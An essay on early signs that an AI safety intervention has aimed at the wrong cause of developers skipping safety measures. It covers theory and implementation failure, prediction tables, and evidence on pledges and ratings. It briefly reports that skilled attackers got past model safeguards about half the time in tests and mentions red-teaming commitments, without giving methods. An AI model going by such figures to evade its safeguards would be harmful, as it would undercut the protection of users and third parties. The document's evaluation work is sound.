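# Early signs that an AI safety intervention has misjudged why developers skip safety measures

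## Why developers skip safety measures, and what it means to treat the wrong cause

Companies that build AI systems often skip safety measures they know about and could apply. Funders, governments and safety organisations try to change this with training, free tools, subsidies, pledges, published ratings and laws. Each attempt relies on a guess about why companies skip the measures, and that guess can be wrong.

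Suppose a foundation pays engineers to build a tool that tests whether a new AI model will help a user break into computer networks. The foundation offers the tool free to eight developers. All eight accept, most send someone to the launch workshop, and a couple praise the project in public. A year later, the usage logs show that none of the eight has run the tool on a model before release.

The foundation in this invented case assumed that developers skipped the test because they had no good way to do it. They may already have had one. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks (standard tests of how models behave), cites earlier evidence that practitioners often write internal evaluation tools, which they consider more relevant than public benchmarks and rarely share. The release schedule may also have left no free week for testing, or the engineer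 who wanted to run the test may have been unable to delay a launch. Each of these causes would have called for a different use of the foundation's money.

Non-adoption means that a developer does not use a safety measure that it knows about and has available. In the example, the measure is the test rather than the foundation's tool, so a developer that runs an equally good test of its own has adopted the measure. An intervention is anything done to raise adoption. The assumed cause is the reason for non-adoption that an intervention tries to remove, and the binding cause is the reason whose removal would actually raise adoption now.

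The "now" in that last definition matters because a team can have several reasons for skipping a safety measure at once. If a team lacks both a tool and the time to use it, the lack of time will still stop it after the foundation provides the tool. The foundation would have identified a real obstacle but not the binding cause.

### Six candidate causes

Explanations for non-adoption fall into roughly six kinds, though real cases mix them.

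| Candidate cause | An intervention that fits | One that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing: staff have not heard of the measure, or doubt that it works | Training, or a demonstration on the developer's own model | A subsidy, since nobody claims money for a measure they have never heard of |
| Not being able: the developer lacks the tool, the access or the skilled people | A free tool, with engineers to install it | A pledge, which gives no one the missing skill |
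| Cost: the measure takes computing power and staff time, or makes the product less useful | A subsidy, or a cheaper version of the measure | A course on why the measure matters |
| Fear of falling behind rivals: a careful developer launches later than a careless one | A rule that binds all competitors from the same date | A free tool for one developer, which must still delay its launch to use it |
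| No one with authority to insist: safety staff ask for the measure and product managers overrule them | A named officer with the power to stop a release | More training for the safety staff, who already agree |
| Culture: people win promotion by shipping fast and treat checks as friction | Leaders who change what earns promotion | Another compulsory form, which staff can fill in and forget |

Some of these causes are hard to tell apart from outside. Developers deterred by cost and developers afraid of rivals both say "we can't afford the delay", but if every competitor has to accept the same delay, only the cost remains. Missing authority and a culture that scorns checks also resemble each other, but where authority is missing, somebody inside wants the measure and loses the argument, while in such a culture hardly anyone raises it.

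The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes most of the six causes among AI developers. A company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Many harms fall on third parties, so the company that could prevent them does not suffer all the damage. Leadership and incentives affect how risk policies operate in practice, and for some dangers there is not yet a reliable test to adopt. But these are mostly arguments from incentives, and the report lists the obstacles companies face in keeping their commitments among the gaps in the evidence, so people designing an intervention for AI developers cannot look up which cause is the binding one.

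*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If this is right (it is expert judgement rather than a tally of cases), inability is often the wrong explanation for why developers skip safety measures. The agenda does not say it is always wrong, and its assessment varies by problem. For child sexual abuse material, it calls the science comparatively mature and locates the "binding constraint" in standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. For systems of many interacting AI agents, it describes much of the practice as still at the research stage.

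*International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. We would not expect that pattern if companies were generally indifferent to safety. The cause may well differ from measure to measure within the same company. If so, "why don't developers adopt safety measures?" is too coarse a question. The pattern may also arise because outsiders can see a watermark far more easily than a security programme.

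Medicine has much better data on what happens when a remedy does not match the cause. *Enhancing the Impact of Implementation Strategies in Healthcare* (Powell, Fernandez and colleagues, 2019) reviews attempts to get clinicians to use treatments and procedures already supported by good evidence. Printed educational materials improved practice by a median of 2 percentage points, and educational meetings by 6. Audit and feedback, in which clinicians see their own performance data, had a median effect of 4.3 points, but the middle half of its results ranged from 0.5 to 16. One explanation that Powell and colleagues report for such spreads is that a strategy works well where it happens to address the real barrier. They note that people commonly choose strategies because "it seemed like a good idea at the time". They also cite a review of 20 studies in which designers had often found barriers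 in the team or the organisation but then chosen remedies that targeted neither.

Medical evidence gives only mixed support for the obvious remedy, which is to diagnose the cause first and tailor the intervention to it. In pooled results from 15 randomised trials, the odds of the desired practice were about 1.56 times as high with tailored strategies. But a later multinational programme set up to improve tailoring produced strategies that had little impact. This may be because people often misidentify the cause even when they look for it carefully. If so, a diagnosis needs checking after launch as well as before.

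The effect sizes from the medical trials do not carry over to AI. Those trials covered thousands of clinicians, many of them in randomised comparisons, while there are only about a dozen leading AI developers and no comparable set of trials exists for them. People who design interventions for AI probably share the habit of treating a convenient cause, because they work under much the same pressures as their counterparts in medicine.

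### From intervention to outcome

An intervention that succeeds does so through a chain:

intervention → weaker assumed cause → more adoption → fewer incidents

In the foundation's case, the free tool should leave more developers with a working test. Having the test should lead them to run it before release, which should help them catch dangerous models and so reduce break-ins. The first observable change, here the number of developers with the tool installed and working, is the proximal outcome. It should appear before adoption changes.

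A little arithmetic shows why the middle of the chain deserves measurement. Let Δc be the change in the share of developers free of the assumed cause, and Δa the change in the share that use the measure. Then

Δa = r × Δc

where r is how strongly adoption responds when the cause goes away. Suppose working installations rise from one developer in eight to seven, so that Δc is 0.75, and nobody runs the test. Then r is about zero: six developers lost the supposed obstacle and none of them moved. This is theory failure, in which an intervention reaches developers and changes what it aimed at, but adoption does not follow. Now suppose the installer kept crashing and working installations rose only from one to two. Nobody runs the test in this case either, but Δc is 0.125 and the result says almost nothing about r. This is implementation failure, in which the delivery was too weak or too poor to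 change what the intervention aimed at.

In both versions, the foundation's files show zero runs. Fixing the installer and trying again makes sense after an implementation failure, but after a theory failure a better installer only adds to the loss. Evaluators who record only final adoption cannot tell which failure occurred. This gap is common even in medicine, where Powell and colleagues found that studies seldom mention the mechanism through which a strategy should work, let alone test it.

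A developer may also adopt a measure in full and still have incidents because the measure is weak. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that, in tests, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If the number of incidents stays flat after full adoption, the sponsor may therefore have correctly judged why developers held back but overestimated what the measure could do.

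### Developers, safety frameworks and the law in late 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training one of these models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve frontier developers that had published a safety framework by November 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

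A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. It usually consists mainly of conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The promises differ a good deal in strength. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026, Meta ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level, while Nvidia called for a detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval at its top level. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited.

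These documents began as voluntary policies, and law now refers to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (bill digest, CalMatters). The size threshold is $500 million in revenue (MultiState, 2025), and violations carry civil penalties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

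The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, guides companies in meeting them. For the most advanced models, the Code covers largely the same topics as a safety framework: evaluation, mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents.

Laws also rest on assumptions about why developers skip safety measures, and California's assumption seems to have changed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. That approach makes sense if developers know what to do but outsiders cannot see whether they do it. Two more laws, signed in September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require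 any developer to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). They would make sense if the problem were a shortage of credible auditors. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which came in November and are not yet law, would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. That makes most sense if companies will not do enough voluntarily. These causes are inferred from what each measure would fix, but they lead to different predictions about what developers will do next.

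### Four signals of a wrong diagnosis

Incidents can take years to accumulate into a usable count. Four kinds of behaviour may show sooner that an intervention has aimed at the wrong cause:

- Developers agree that a measure is right, attend the training or sign the pledge, and go on working as before.
- Policies and reports multiply while the incident rate, meaning harmful or unauthorised events per unit of time or use, stays flat.
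- Developers accept a free or subsidised tool and do not use it in real work.
- A developer responds to a requirement by threatening to leave the market, withhold a product or quit the scheme.

All four have innocent explanations as well, so none of them settles the matter alone.

Early signs matter because an intervention aimed at the wrong cause can look successful for a long time. The foundation's first annual report would have shown eight partners, a full workshop and praise from industry, and its board might have renewed the grant on that basis. Meanwhile, the intervention loses goodwill. There are only about a dozen frontier developers in the world, so an organisation that wastes the time of three has lost the goodwill of a quarter of its audience. The safety staff who argued internally for the tool will also find it harder to argue for the next one.

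The largest loss from treating the wrong cause may be time. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. A sponsor who waits two years for incident data will therefore learn about models that developers have since replaced. Laws are also harder to withdraw than grants. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that governments that respond to AI too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, and a policy becomes harder to remove once auditors earn fees from it and companies have hired staff to comply.

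## Writing down what should change if the diagnosis is right

Eight developers accepted the foundation's free tool, and a year later none had run it on a model before release. A sponsor who still believed in the tool could say that the developers were busy or that a better version was on its way. If two of them had run it once, the same sponsor could have called that a promising start. Almost any result fits a diagnosis if nobody has said beforehand which results would count against it. The foundation could have written at launch that at least four of the eight would run the tool on an unreleased model within six months. If none had done so by then, that would have been evidence against the diagnosis, half a year before the annual report.

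*When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?* (2015) recommends a check of this kind before anyone pays for a full impact study, because so many plausible programmes turn out to have little or no effect. It calls the tool for this check a "falsifiable logic model", a plan of a programme's intermediate steps that is specific enough for early data to contradict.

The foundation needed a prediction about the obstacle it was trying to remove, as well as one about adoption, because zero runs could result from either theory failure or implementation failure.

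### Drawing the causal pathway

In *From Classification to Causality* (2018), Lewis, Klasnja and colleagues set out a four-step method for working out what to predict. They work in implementation science, which studies how proven practices get into routine use, mostly in health care. They cite an estimate that about two-thirds of efforts to do this fail to achieve the intended change, and they give a mismatch between remedy and cause as one reason.

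In a hypothetical example of the steps, a sponsor offers a course to 24 people who test models at six AI developers, four from each. The safety measure is a pre-release test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The sponsor believes developers skip this test because their staff lack the skill to run it.

The sponsor begins by specifying the strategy, the field's word for an intervention. "Training" is too vague because it can include lectures, demonstrations, role play, feedback and shadowing, each of which may work differently. Lewis and colleagues ask for the smallest component that still contains the active ingredient. Here that means two days of lectures, then supervised practice with feedback.

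The next item is the mechanism, the process through which the strategy has its effect. For lectures the mechanism is learning, and for practice with feedback it is reflection on one's own performance. Both happen in people's heads, so the sponsor can seldom observe them directly and has to look for what they produce.

Those products are the proximal outcomes, which the third step separates from distal ones. Lectures should produce knowledge, and practice with feedback should produce skill and confidence. The distal outcome is the strategy's goal, in this case adoption, followed by fewer incidents. To find the proximal outcome, the sponsor asks what would be different if the mechanism were working. A good answer is that trainees who could not run the cyber test on their own now can. Attendance is a worse answer, because people can sit through a course and learn nothing.

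The last step covers two kinds of conditions. A precondition has to hold for the process to work at all. Access to a model before its release is a precondition, because trainees who never get it cannot use their new skill on the model. A moderator makes the effect stronger or weaker. A trainee's seniority is a moderator, since a senior tester will find it easier to get the test onto the schedule.

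Lewis, Klasnja and colleagues (2022), in *The mechanics of implementation strategies and measures*, a plan for drawing such diagrams for 30 common strategies, put a seventh element at the centre: the barrier that the strategy targets. This is the assumed cause. A proximal outcome should then provide evidence that the mechanism is working or that the barrier has changed. The two can come apart. All 24 trainees might learn to run the cyber test and then move to other teams, which would leave their employers as short of skill as before. The full pathway for the course is:

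supervised practice → learning and reflection → trainees can run the test → developers have staff who can run it → developers run it before release

Every arrow is a guess, and health research offers little evidence to support such guesses. *A systematic review of empirical studies examining mechanisms of implementation in health* (Lewis, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) checked 46 studies against seven criteria from the psychologist Alan Kazdin. The criteria require, among other things, that the proposed mechanism change before the outcome does, that more of it produce more of the outcome, and that the result recur across studies. No study met all seven criteria, and 39 met three or fewer. Although 42 gave a plausible explanation, only 13 manipulated the strategy or the supposed mechanism experimentally. *Optimizing Implementation in Cancer Control (OPTICC)* (Lewis, Hannon and colleagues, 2021)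 gives a slightly different count, crediting this review and an earlier one with a single supported mechanism between them.

Seven criteria are a lot for one study to meet, so the review does not show that the strategies fail. But a sponsor has no proven causal chain to reuse. Evidence is most lacking for pledges, ratings and laws, because none of the 46 studies proposed a mechanism at the system or policy level.

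### Did the cause weaken, and did adoption rise?

Once the sponsor has measured both the assumed cause and adoption, there are four possible results.

| | Adoption rose | Adoption did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed cause weakened | The diagnosis survives | Theory failure: this was not the binding cause |
| Assumed cause did not weaken | Something else raised adoption | No verdict on the diagnosis, usually because of implementation failure |

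If 20 of the 24 trainees can now run the cyber test and five of the six developers run it before release, these results fit the diagnosis, though a new law or a public scandal could also have produced them by making trainees study harder and developers test more. Two of Kazdin's criteria are easy to apply here. Skill should have risen before testing did, and testing should have risen most where skill rose most. If a developer whose trainees all failed began testing in the same week as the others, the course is probably not the reason.

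If 20 trainees can run the test and their employers still release models without running it, the result is theory failure, meaning that the diagnosis was wrong. The sponsor should first check that each developer has released a model since the course, because a developer that hasn't has had no chance to use the test.

Sponsors are most likely to misread the bottom-left result, in which adoption rises although the assumed cause has not changed, because it looks like success. For example, trainees fail the practical exercise as often as before, yet their employers have begun to run the cyber test. Perhaps a large customer started asking for the results, in which case the sponsor can stop paying for the course. Or the course may have worked by bringing together testers from rival companies, who learned that the others already ran the test. In that case, the sponsor should keep the meetings and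 drop the lectures. The exercise may instead be measuring the wrong skill. A sponsor who simply credits the training will repeat it at six more developers, where it may not increase adoption.

When neither figure changes, the usual explanation is poor delivery, as with the foundation's crashing installer. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* cites a parenting course that clearly improved parents' behaviour when staff delivered it as designed, but had much less effect when they did not.

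But a well-delivered course can end up in the same cell, either because it can't teach the skill or because the trainees already had it, so there was no obstacle to weaken. An exercise on the first morning would reveal the second case. If 20 of the 24 trainees can already run the cyber test, the diagnosis is wrong, and the sponsor has learned this from a single exercise.

### Where the distinction comes from

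In 1971 the American sociologist Edward Suchman distinguished two kinds of programme failure. *Evaluation Research* (Chatterjee, Olsen and Holland, 1976) reproduces his model, in which a programme's activity sets off a causal process and that process produces the desired effect. A break in the first link is "program failure", and a break in the second is "theory failure". Suchman thought evaluators should examine only the first link and leave the second to other research. A sponsor looking for a wrong diagnosis needs evaluators to examine the second link too, because that is where a wrong diagnosis shows.

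Chatterjee and colleagues disagreed with the model on another point. They argued that a programme's failure to move the causal process also casts doubt on a theory, because somebody had a reason for expecting the activity to work. The newsletter article *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains that Weiss, another early figure in evaluation research, separated the two kinds of theory into implementation theory and programmatic theory, which concerns how participants respond to the service.

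A case in Chatterjee and colleagues' paper shows how easily the links get confused. A county in Florida set up a programme to coordinate care for patients leaving state mental hospitals. After two years, 72% of its patients had received community services, compared with 92% in a similar county with no coordinator, and 47% had returned to hospital, compared with 39%. This case belongs in the bottom-right cell because patients in the programme got less care, and got it later, so their return to hospital is weak evidence of what well-coordinated care would have achieved. The results are therefore too weak to support theories that trace mental illness to social conditions, although Chatterjee and colleagues interpret them that way.

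Evaluators make a "type III error" when they judge a programme that nobody delivered. The name follows the statistical terms for a false alarm (type I) and a missed effect (type II). The classic case is Dobson and Cook's study of a programme for ex-offenders. According to *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions*, only one participant in twenty received the programme as the study described it, so nobody could attribute the outcomes to it.

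The phrase has since spread to other mistakes. *Interim Evaluation of the Project P.A.T.H.S*, on a youth programme, extends it to good results that come from activities other than the intended ones, which is the bottom-left cell. *An Alternative Approach to Analyze Ipsative Data. Revisiting Experiential Learning Theory* notes that statisticians have also used it for the right answer to the wrong question. An excellent course aimed at the wrong cause would be a type III error in the statisticians' sense but not in Dobson and Cook's, so it is safer to say which link failed.

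### Three failed strategies in a Boston clinic

*Failing to Succeed* (Austad, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) draws causal pathways for three strategies that had already failed. A Boston hospital wanted clinicians in its weight-management clinic to check patients for liver scarring, which is common in people with obesity and causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Clinicians can estimate the risk with a score based on age and three routine blood results. A high score should lead to a scan or referral.

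The planning team concluded from its own clinical experience that this rarely happened because clinicians knew too little about the disease, had to calculate the score by hand, and had more urgent things to deal with in the appointment. The team chose a computer alert that calculated the score, a single teaching session, and a respected colleague (a "clinical champion") to encourage and help the others. In six months, clinicians ordered three scans, up from none in the six months before, and made seven referrals, up from two.

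The alert failed early in its pathway. Only 54.2% of patients had the recent blood results needed for the calculation. When the results were available, the software always produced a score, but clinicians ignored 85.9% of the alerts that followed. Many never opened the part of the record where the alert appeared, and others opened it after the patient had gone home. The alert did not work as a reminder for either group, so this was largely implementation failure.

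The teaching had more effect. Clinicians told interviewers that the session and the champion had improved their knowledge, but they distrusted the score and had other priorities. Knowledge rose but practice hardly changed, which is closer to theory failure. However, the evidence that knowledge rose is weak, because it rests on the clinicians' own word and nobody tested them before and after.

The planning team had listed lack of time as a barrier from the start. The alert saved clinicians a calculation, but nothing in the package made time in the appointment to talk about the liver. When Austad and colleagues planned a version for primary care, where appointments are even shorter, they came up with no new strategy for this problem. Lewis and colleagues (2021) note that when designers report how they rank barriers, they favour those that are feasible to address over those most likely to make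 the project fail.

Austad and colleagues point out that counting, during the pilot, how often the software calculated a score and how often clinicians responded to an alert would have shown that the later steps could not follow. Kim and Lewis (2026), in *Matters arising*, a published commentary on the study, agree that proximal outcomes let a team see in near real time whether a strategy is working. They also caution that some of the failures were foreseeable, since a search of the records before launch could have shown, for example, how many patients lacked blood results. They add that a pathway drawn in hindsight explains a failure but predicts nothing until somebody tests it on a new project, and that its neatness can create false certainty. Because Lewis helped to devise the method, these reservations deserve more weight than the praise.

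Such tests are still rare. The primary-care version was a plan based on interviews at the same medical centre. *Implementing a multimodal lifestyle intervention for depression and overweight*, a 2026 study protocol, uses causal pathways as its main planning tool but reports no results.

The clinic resembles an AI developer's evaluation team in some ways, since in both a small group of specialists in one organisation receives a tool and a course. The main difference is that a clinician who trusted the score could order the scan herself, while a tester at an AI developer usually does not set the release date. For a training course to work there, one more person has to agree.

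### A prediction table for the training course

The sponsor of the course fills in the table below before the first session. Its thresholds are judgements about what would make the course worth repeating, and another sponsor might set them higher. The sponsor also records that, at the start, no more than 6 of the 24 trainees can run the cyber test unaided and no more than one of the six developers ran it before its last release. The developers confirm that they plan at least one release within six months and that trainees will have access to unreleased models.

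A second row gives the predictions for an alternative cause, competitive pressure. *The Implementation Research Logic Model* (Smith, Li and Rafferty, 2020) advises listing every relevant barrier, including those a strategy does not address, because a null result is hard to interpret if the alternatives are not listed. In the table, a release is "contested" if a rival has launched or announced a comparable model in the previous 30 days.

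| Assumed cause | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lack the skill | At least 18 of 24 trainees run the test unaided on a practice model | Trainees at 4 or more of the 6 developers have run it on an unreleased model | At least 4 developers complete it before most releases, contested or not | 18 or more trainees pass at month 1, but by month 6 no more than 1 developer completes the test before most releases |
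| Competitive pressure | The same, since people can learn a skill whether or not their employer is in a race | Trainees run it on models with no launch date, and drop it when a rival announces something comparable | Developers complete it before most uncontested releases and few contested ones | Developers complete it before most contested releases too |

The first month's results cannot separate the two causes, because the prediction for that month is the same in both rows. Exam results at that point show that the course teaches its material, which is worth knowing, but not which cause makes developers skip the test. The results at month three give a hint. Separating the causes requires a log of every release that records whether the developer had a trained tester available, whether it completed the cyber test, and whether the release was contested.

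Let U be the share of uncontested releases with a completed test, and C the share of contested ones. The gap is

G = U − C

If developers skipped the test because they lacked skill, and the course fixed that, both shares should be high and G should be near zero, since a competent tester is just as competent in a week when a rival launches. If they skip it because of competitive pressure, G should be large. Suppose the six developers make 20 releases in six months, counting minor updates, and half are contested. They complete the test before seven of the ten uncontested releases and two of the ten contested ones, so G is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If competition made no difference and the nine completed tests fell at random among the 20 releases, seven or more would land on uncontested ones about 3.5% of the time.

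A log with fewer releases provides much weaker evidence. The gap between four completed tests out of five and one out of five is wider, at 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in the same direction about 10% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger in both cases, because releases by the same company tend to resemble each other.

Low completion before both kinds of release would count against lack of skill as the cause, but the cause could still be cost, missing authority, or a race so constant that no release is really uncontested. Telling these apart takes further evidence, such as results from the tests economists use to find which constraint is binding.

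Asking the developers would be quicker than keeping a log, and the sponsor should do both. But Lewis and colleagues note that people may not recognise a barrier, may not recall it when asked, or may prefer not to disclose it. An employee may find "we needed more training" easier to say to an outsider than "my manager overruled me".

Some results will fall between the thresholds, with two or three developers completing the test before most releases. The sponsor should decide beforehand how to handle these results, for instance by giving each developer one more release and then counting fewer than four developers completing the test as a failure. The sponsor should also give a dated copy of the table to someone with no stake in the course, because a sponsor who has spent six months on it will find plausible reasons to lower the thresholds.

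## Developers agree but do not change what they do

Suppose the sponsor of the cyber-test course had instead guessed that developers skip the test because their managers doubt it matters. The sponsor pays for a briefing at which a model breaks into a practice network. In a poll before the briefing, managers at two of the six developers agree that the test should be run before every release. In a poll afterwards, managers at all six agree. Six months later, only one developer runs the test before release, and it already did so before the briefing.

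If the managers meant what they said, the briefing removed their doubt, but they still did not adopt the safety measures. In that case, doubt was not the main obstacle, and further briefings would be aimed at people who already agree. A poll before the briefing, like the exercise on the first morning of the course, can also show that there was little doubt to remove.

But the managers may not have meant it. A manager who privately thinks the test is a waste of time may still agree with a funder to stay on good terms. In that case, doubt could still be stopping the company from running the test, and the briefing failed to reduce it. The sponsor can check this by looking at what people do about the things they control. A head of testing who believes in the cyber test can put it on her own team's task list this week without asking anyone. If she does and the company still releases models without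 the test, something other than her doubt is the obstacle. If she doesn't, the sponsor has little reason to think the briefing persuaded her.

### How much action agreement usually produces

Even sincere people often fail to do what they intend, so a sponsor needs some idea of how large a gap is normal. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experimental tests. Each test randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared what the two groups did. On average, the treatments raised intention by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person ranked above about 75% of the control group on intention, but only about 64% on behaviour.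 If the treatments had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

In the notation of the first section, r is 0.36 / 0.66, or about 0.55, with both changes measured in standard deviations. So persuasion that works usually changes some behaviour. The figure may overstate the effect of intention, since a treatment can also change behaviour in other ways, such as by giving people practice.

Observational studies show much the same relationship between intention and behaviour as the experiments, even though the effect in the experiments looks modest and the observational one is conventionally called large. Prestwich (2015) describes a review of 422 observational studies, with 82,107 participants, in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variance in behaviour. McDermott (2016) gives the matching correlation as 0.53. Given the 0.66 change in intention in the experiments, that correlation would predict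 a change in behaviour of 0.35 (0.66 × 0.53), which is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found.

Observational studies can't show that intention caused the behavior. People who intend to exercise may also have more free time, which could explain part of the correlation between intention and exercise. McDermott notes that a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau contrasts with the 2006 result, so 0.55 is only a rough guide.

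That figure is probably too high for AI developers. Someone who decides to exercise can act on that decision alone, but in a company one person may agree with a safety measure, another may control the engineers, and a third may set the release date. The small median effect of educational meetings on clinicians, reported in the review by Powell and colleagues, also suggests a lower figure.

A sponsor should therefore expect some of the newly persuaded developers to act, but should be cautious about drawing conclusions if none do, because the group is so small. In the example, four developers changed their minds. If each then had an even chance of adopting the test, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them did (0.5⁴). If each had a one-in-four chance, that figure would be about 32% (0.75⁴). Seeing no adoption among the four is good evidence that persuasion doesn't strongly affect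 adoption, but only weak evidence that it has no effect at all.

### Pairing each statement with something costly

A poll records what developers say, so the sponsor needs a second column for what each developer gave up. Staff, computing time and release dates are the most useful entries because developers have other uses for all of them.

| What the developer says | Costly act to look for | Cheap substitute to ignore |
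|---|---|---|
| "This test is essential" | A completed test on the released version, dated before the release | A blog post explaining why the test matters |
| "We are investing in this" | More full-time staff assigned to the work than a year ago | A new name for an existing team |
| "Our testers get what they need" | Processor hours booked for the test and used for it | An invitation to request processor hours |
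| "We would delay a launch for this" | A launch that moved because the test was unfinished | A policy that allows a delay |

The developer has to pay the cost itself. If the sponsor pays for the processor hours, the developer's use of them shows little about what it would give up.

Launch delays need the most careful interpretation. A developer that leaves enough time for testing never has to postpone a launch, so a record with no delays is not evidence of indifference. For launches where the test was unfinished on the planned day, the sponsor should count how often the developer waited.

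What developers will and won't give up is also a clue to the cause. Suppose all six developers assign a tester, five use their own computing time, and one finishes the test before release. They have paid for staff and computing, so neither disbelief nor a tight budget explains much. The remaining explanations involve the release date, such as fear of rivals or testers' lack of authority to delay a launch. If none of the six had assigned a tester, disbelief, cost and culture would all still be possible.

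The sponsor also has to allow for planning delays, since a company that agrees in March may have no free staff until its next budget. But a company that is planning to act usually assigns the task to someone, includes it in the budget, and schedules the test for a named release. The sponsor can ask for evidence of these steps when the company agrees, and set the deadline at the first release after the next budget. If a company says "We fully support this" but gives no owner or date, the sponsor should count that only as a statement.

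### What 16 companies did after signing

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them close to the original wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator if they found adequate evidence in its own public documents. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

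Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. Apple scored lowest at 13%. Scores varied just as widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models; the other eight averaged 84% |
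| Public reporting about models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do; 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two documented a trust and safety team with real resources or authority |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; 2 had arrangements to share with government |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find flaws) | 35% | Seven documented doing it in-house; 2 covered every listed risk |
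| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or 11 companies scored zero |

Both figures for model weights come from the paper. They differ because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in the results table.

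Several of these commitments combine an easy action with a more demanding one. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Every company described its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues point out is also good advertising, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations, which may expose a product's faults. One would expect this pattern from companies that accept a commitment in principle but avoid the parts that could put them at a disadvantage.

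Wang and colleagues could see only what companies published, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing scored the same as one that did nothing. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and keeping quiet about security can be prudent. The low score for model weights is therefore weak evidence that companies failed to protect them. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards, because a reward attracts few reports if outsiders don't know about it. It is also a weaker excuse for missing safety evaluations, because companies had promised to publish them, although the promise exempted results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

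Vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a pledge. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of scores, and Wang and colleagues name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason for the disagreements. Meta, for example, said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, while Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Both readings are defensible. A company could also argue that the July 2023 version covered none of its models, because it applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time. A sponsor who wants to use a pledge as a test should specify the burdensome action it requires, and the date for that action, before anyone signs.

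The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study shows how closely their conduct matched the promises at one moment, but not how much of that match the promises caused.

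Planning delay explains little of the 24-percentage-point gap between the two groups. Both had more than 15 months to act, and a two-month head start is unlikely to have made that much difference. Delay could explain more of Apple's score, since Apple signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The commitments therefore provide moderate evidence of agreement without action, strongest for outside reporting of flaws and publication of safety evaluations. They do not explain why companies held back. A company may have signed to please the White House without agreeing with the case for every measure. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories. For example, several companies that mostly do not develop models committed to securing model weights.

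### Grades for nine companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

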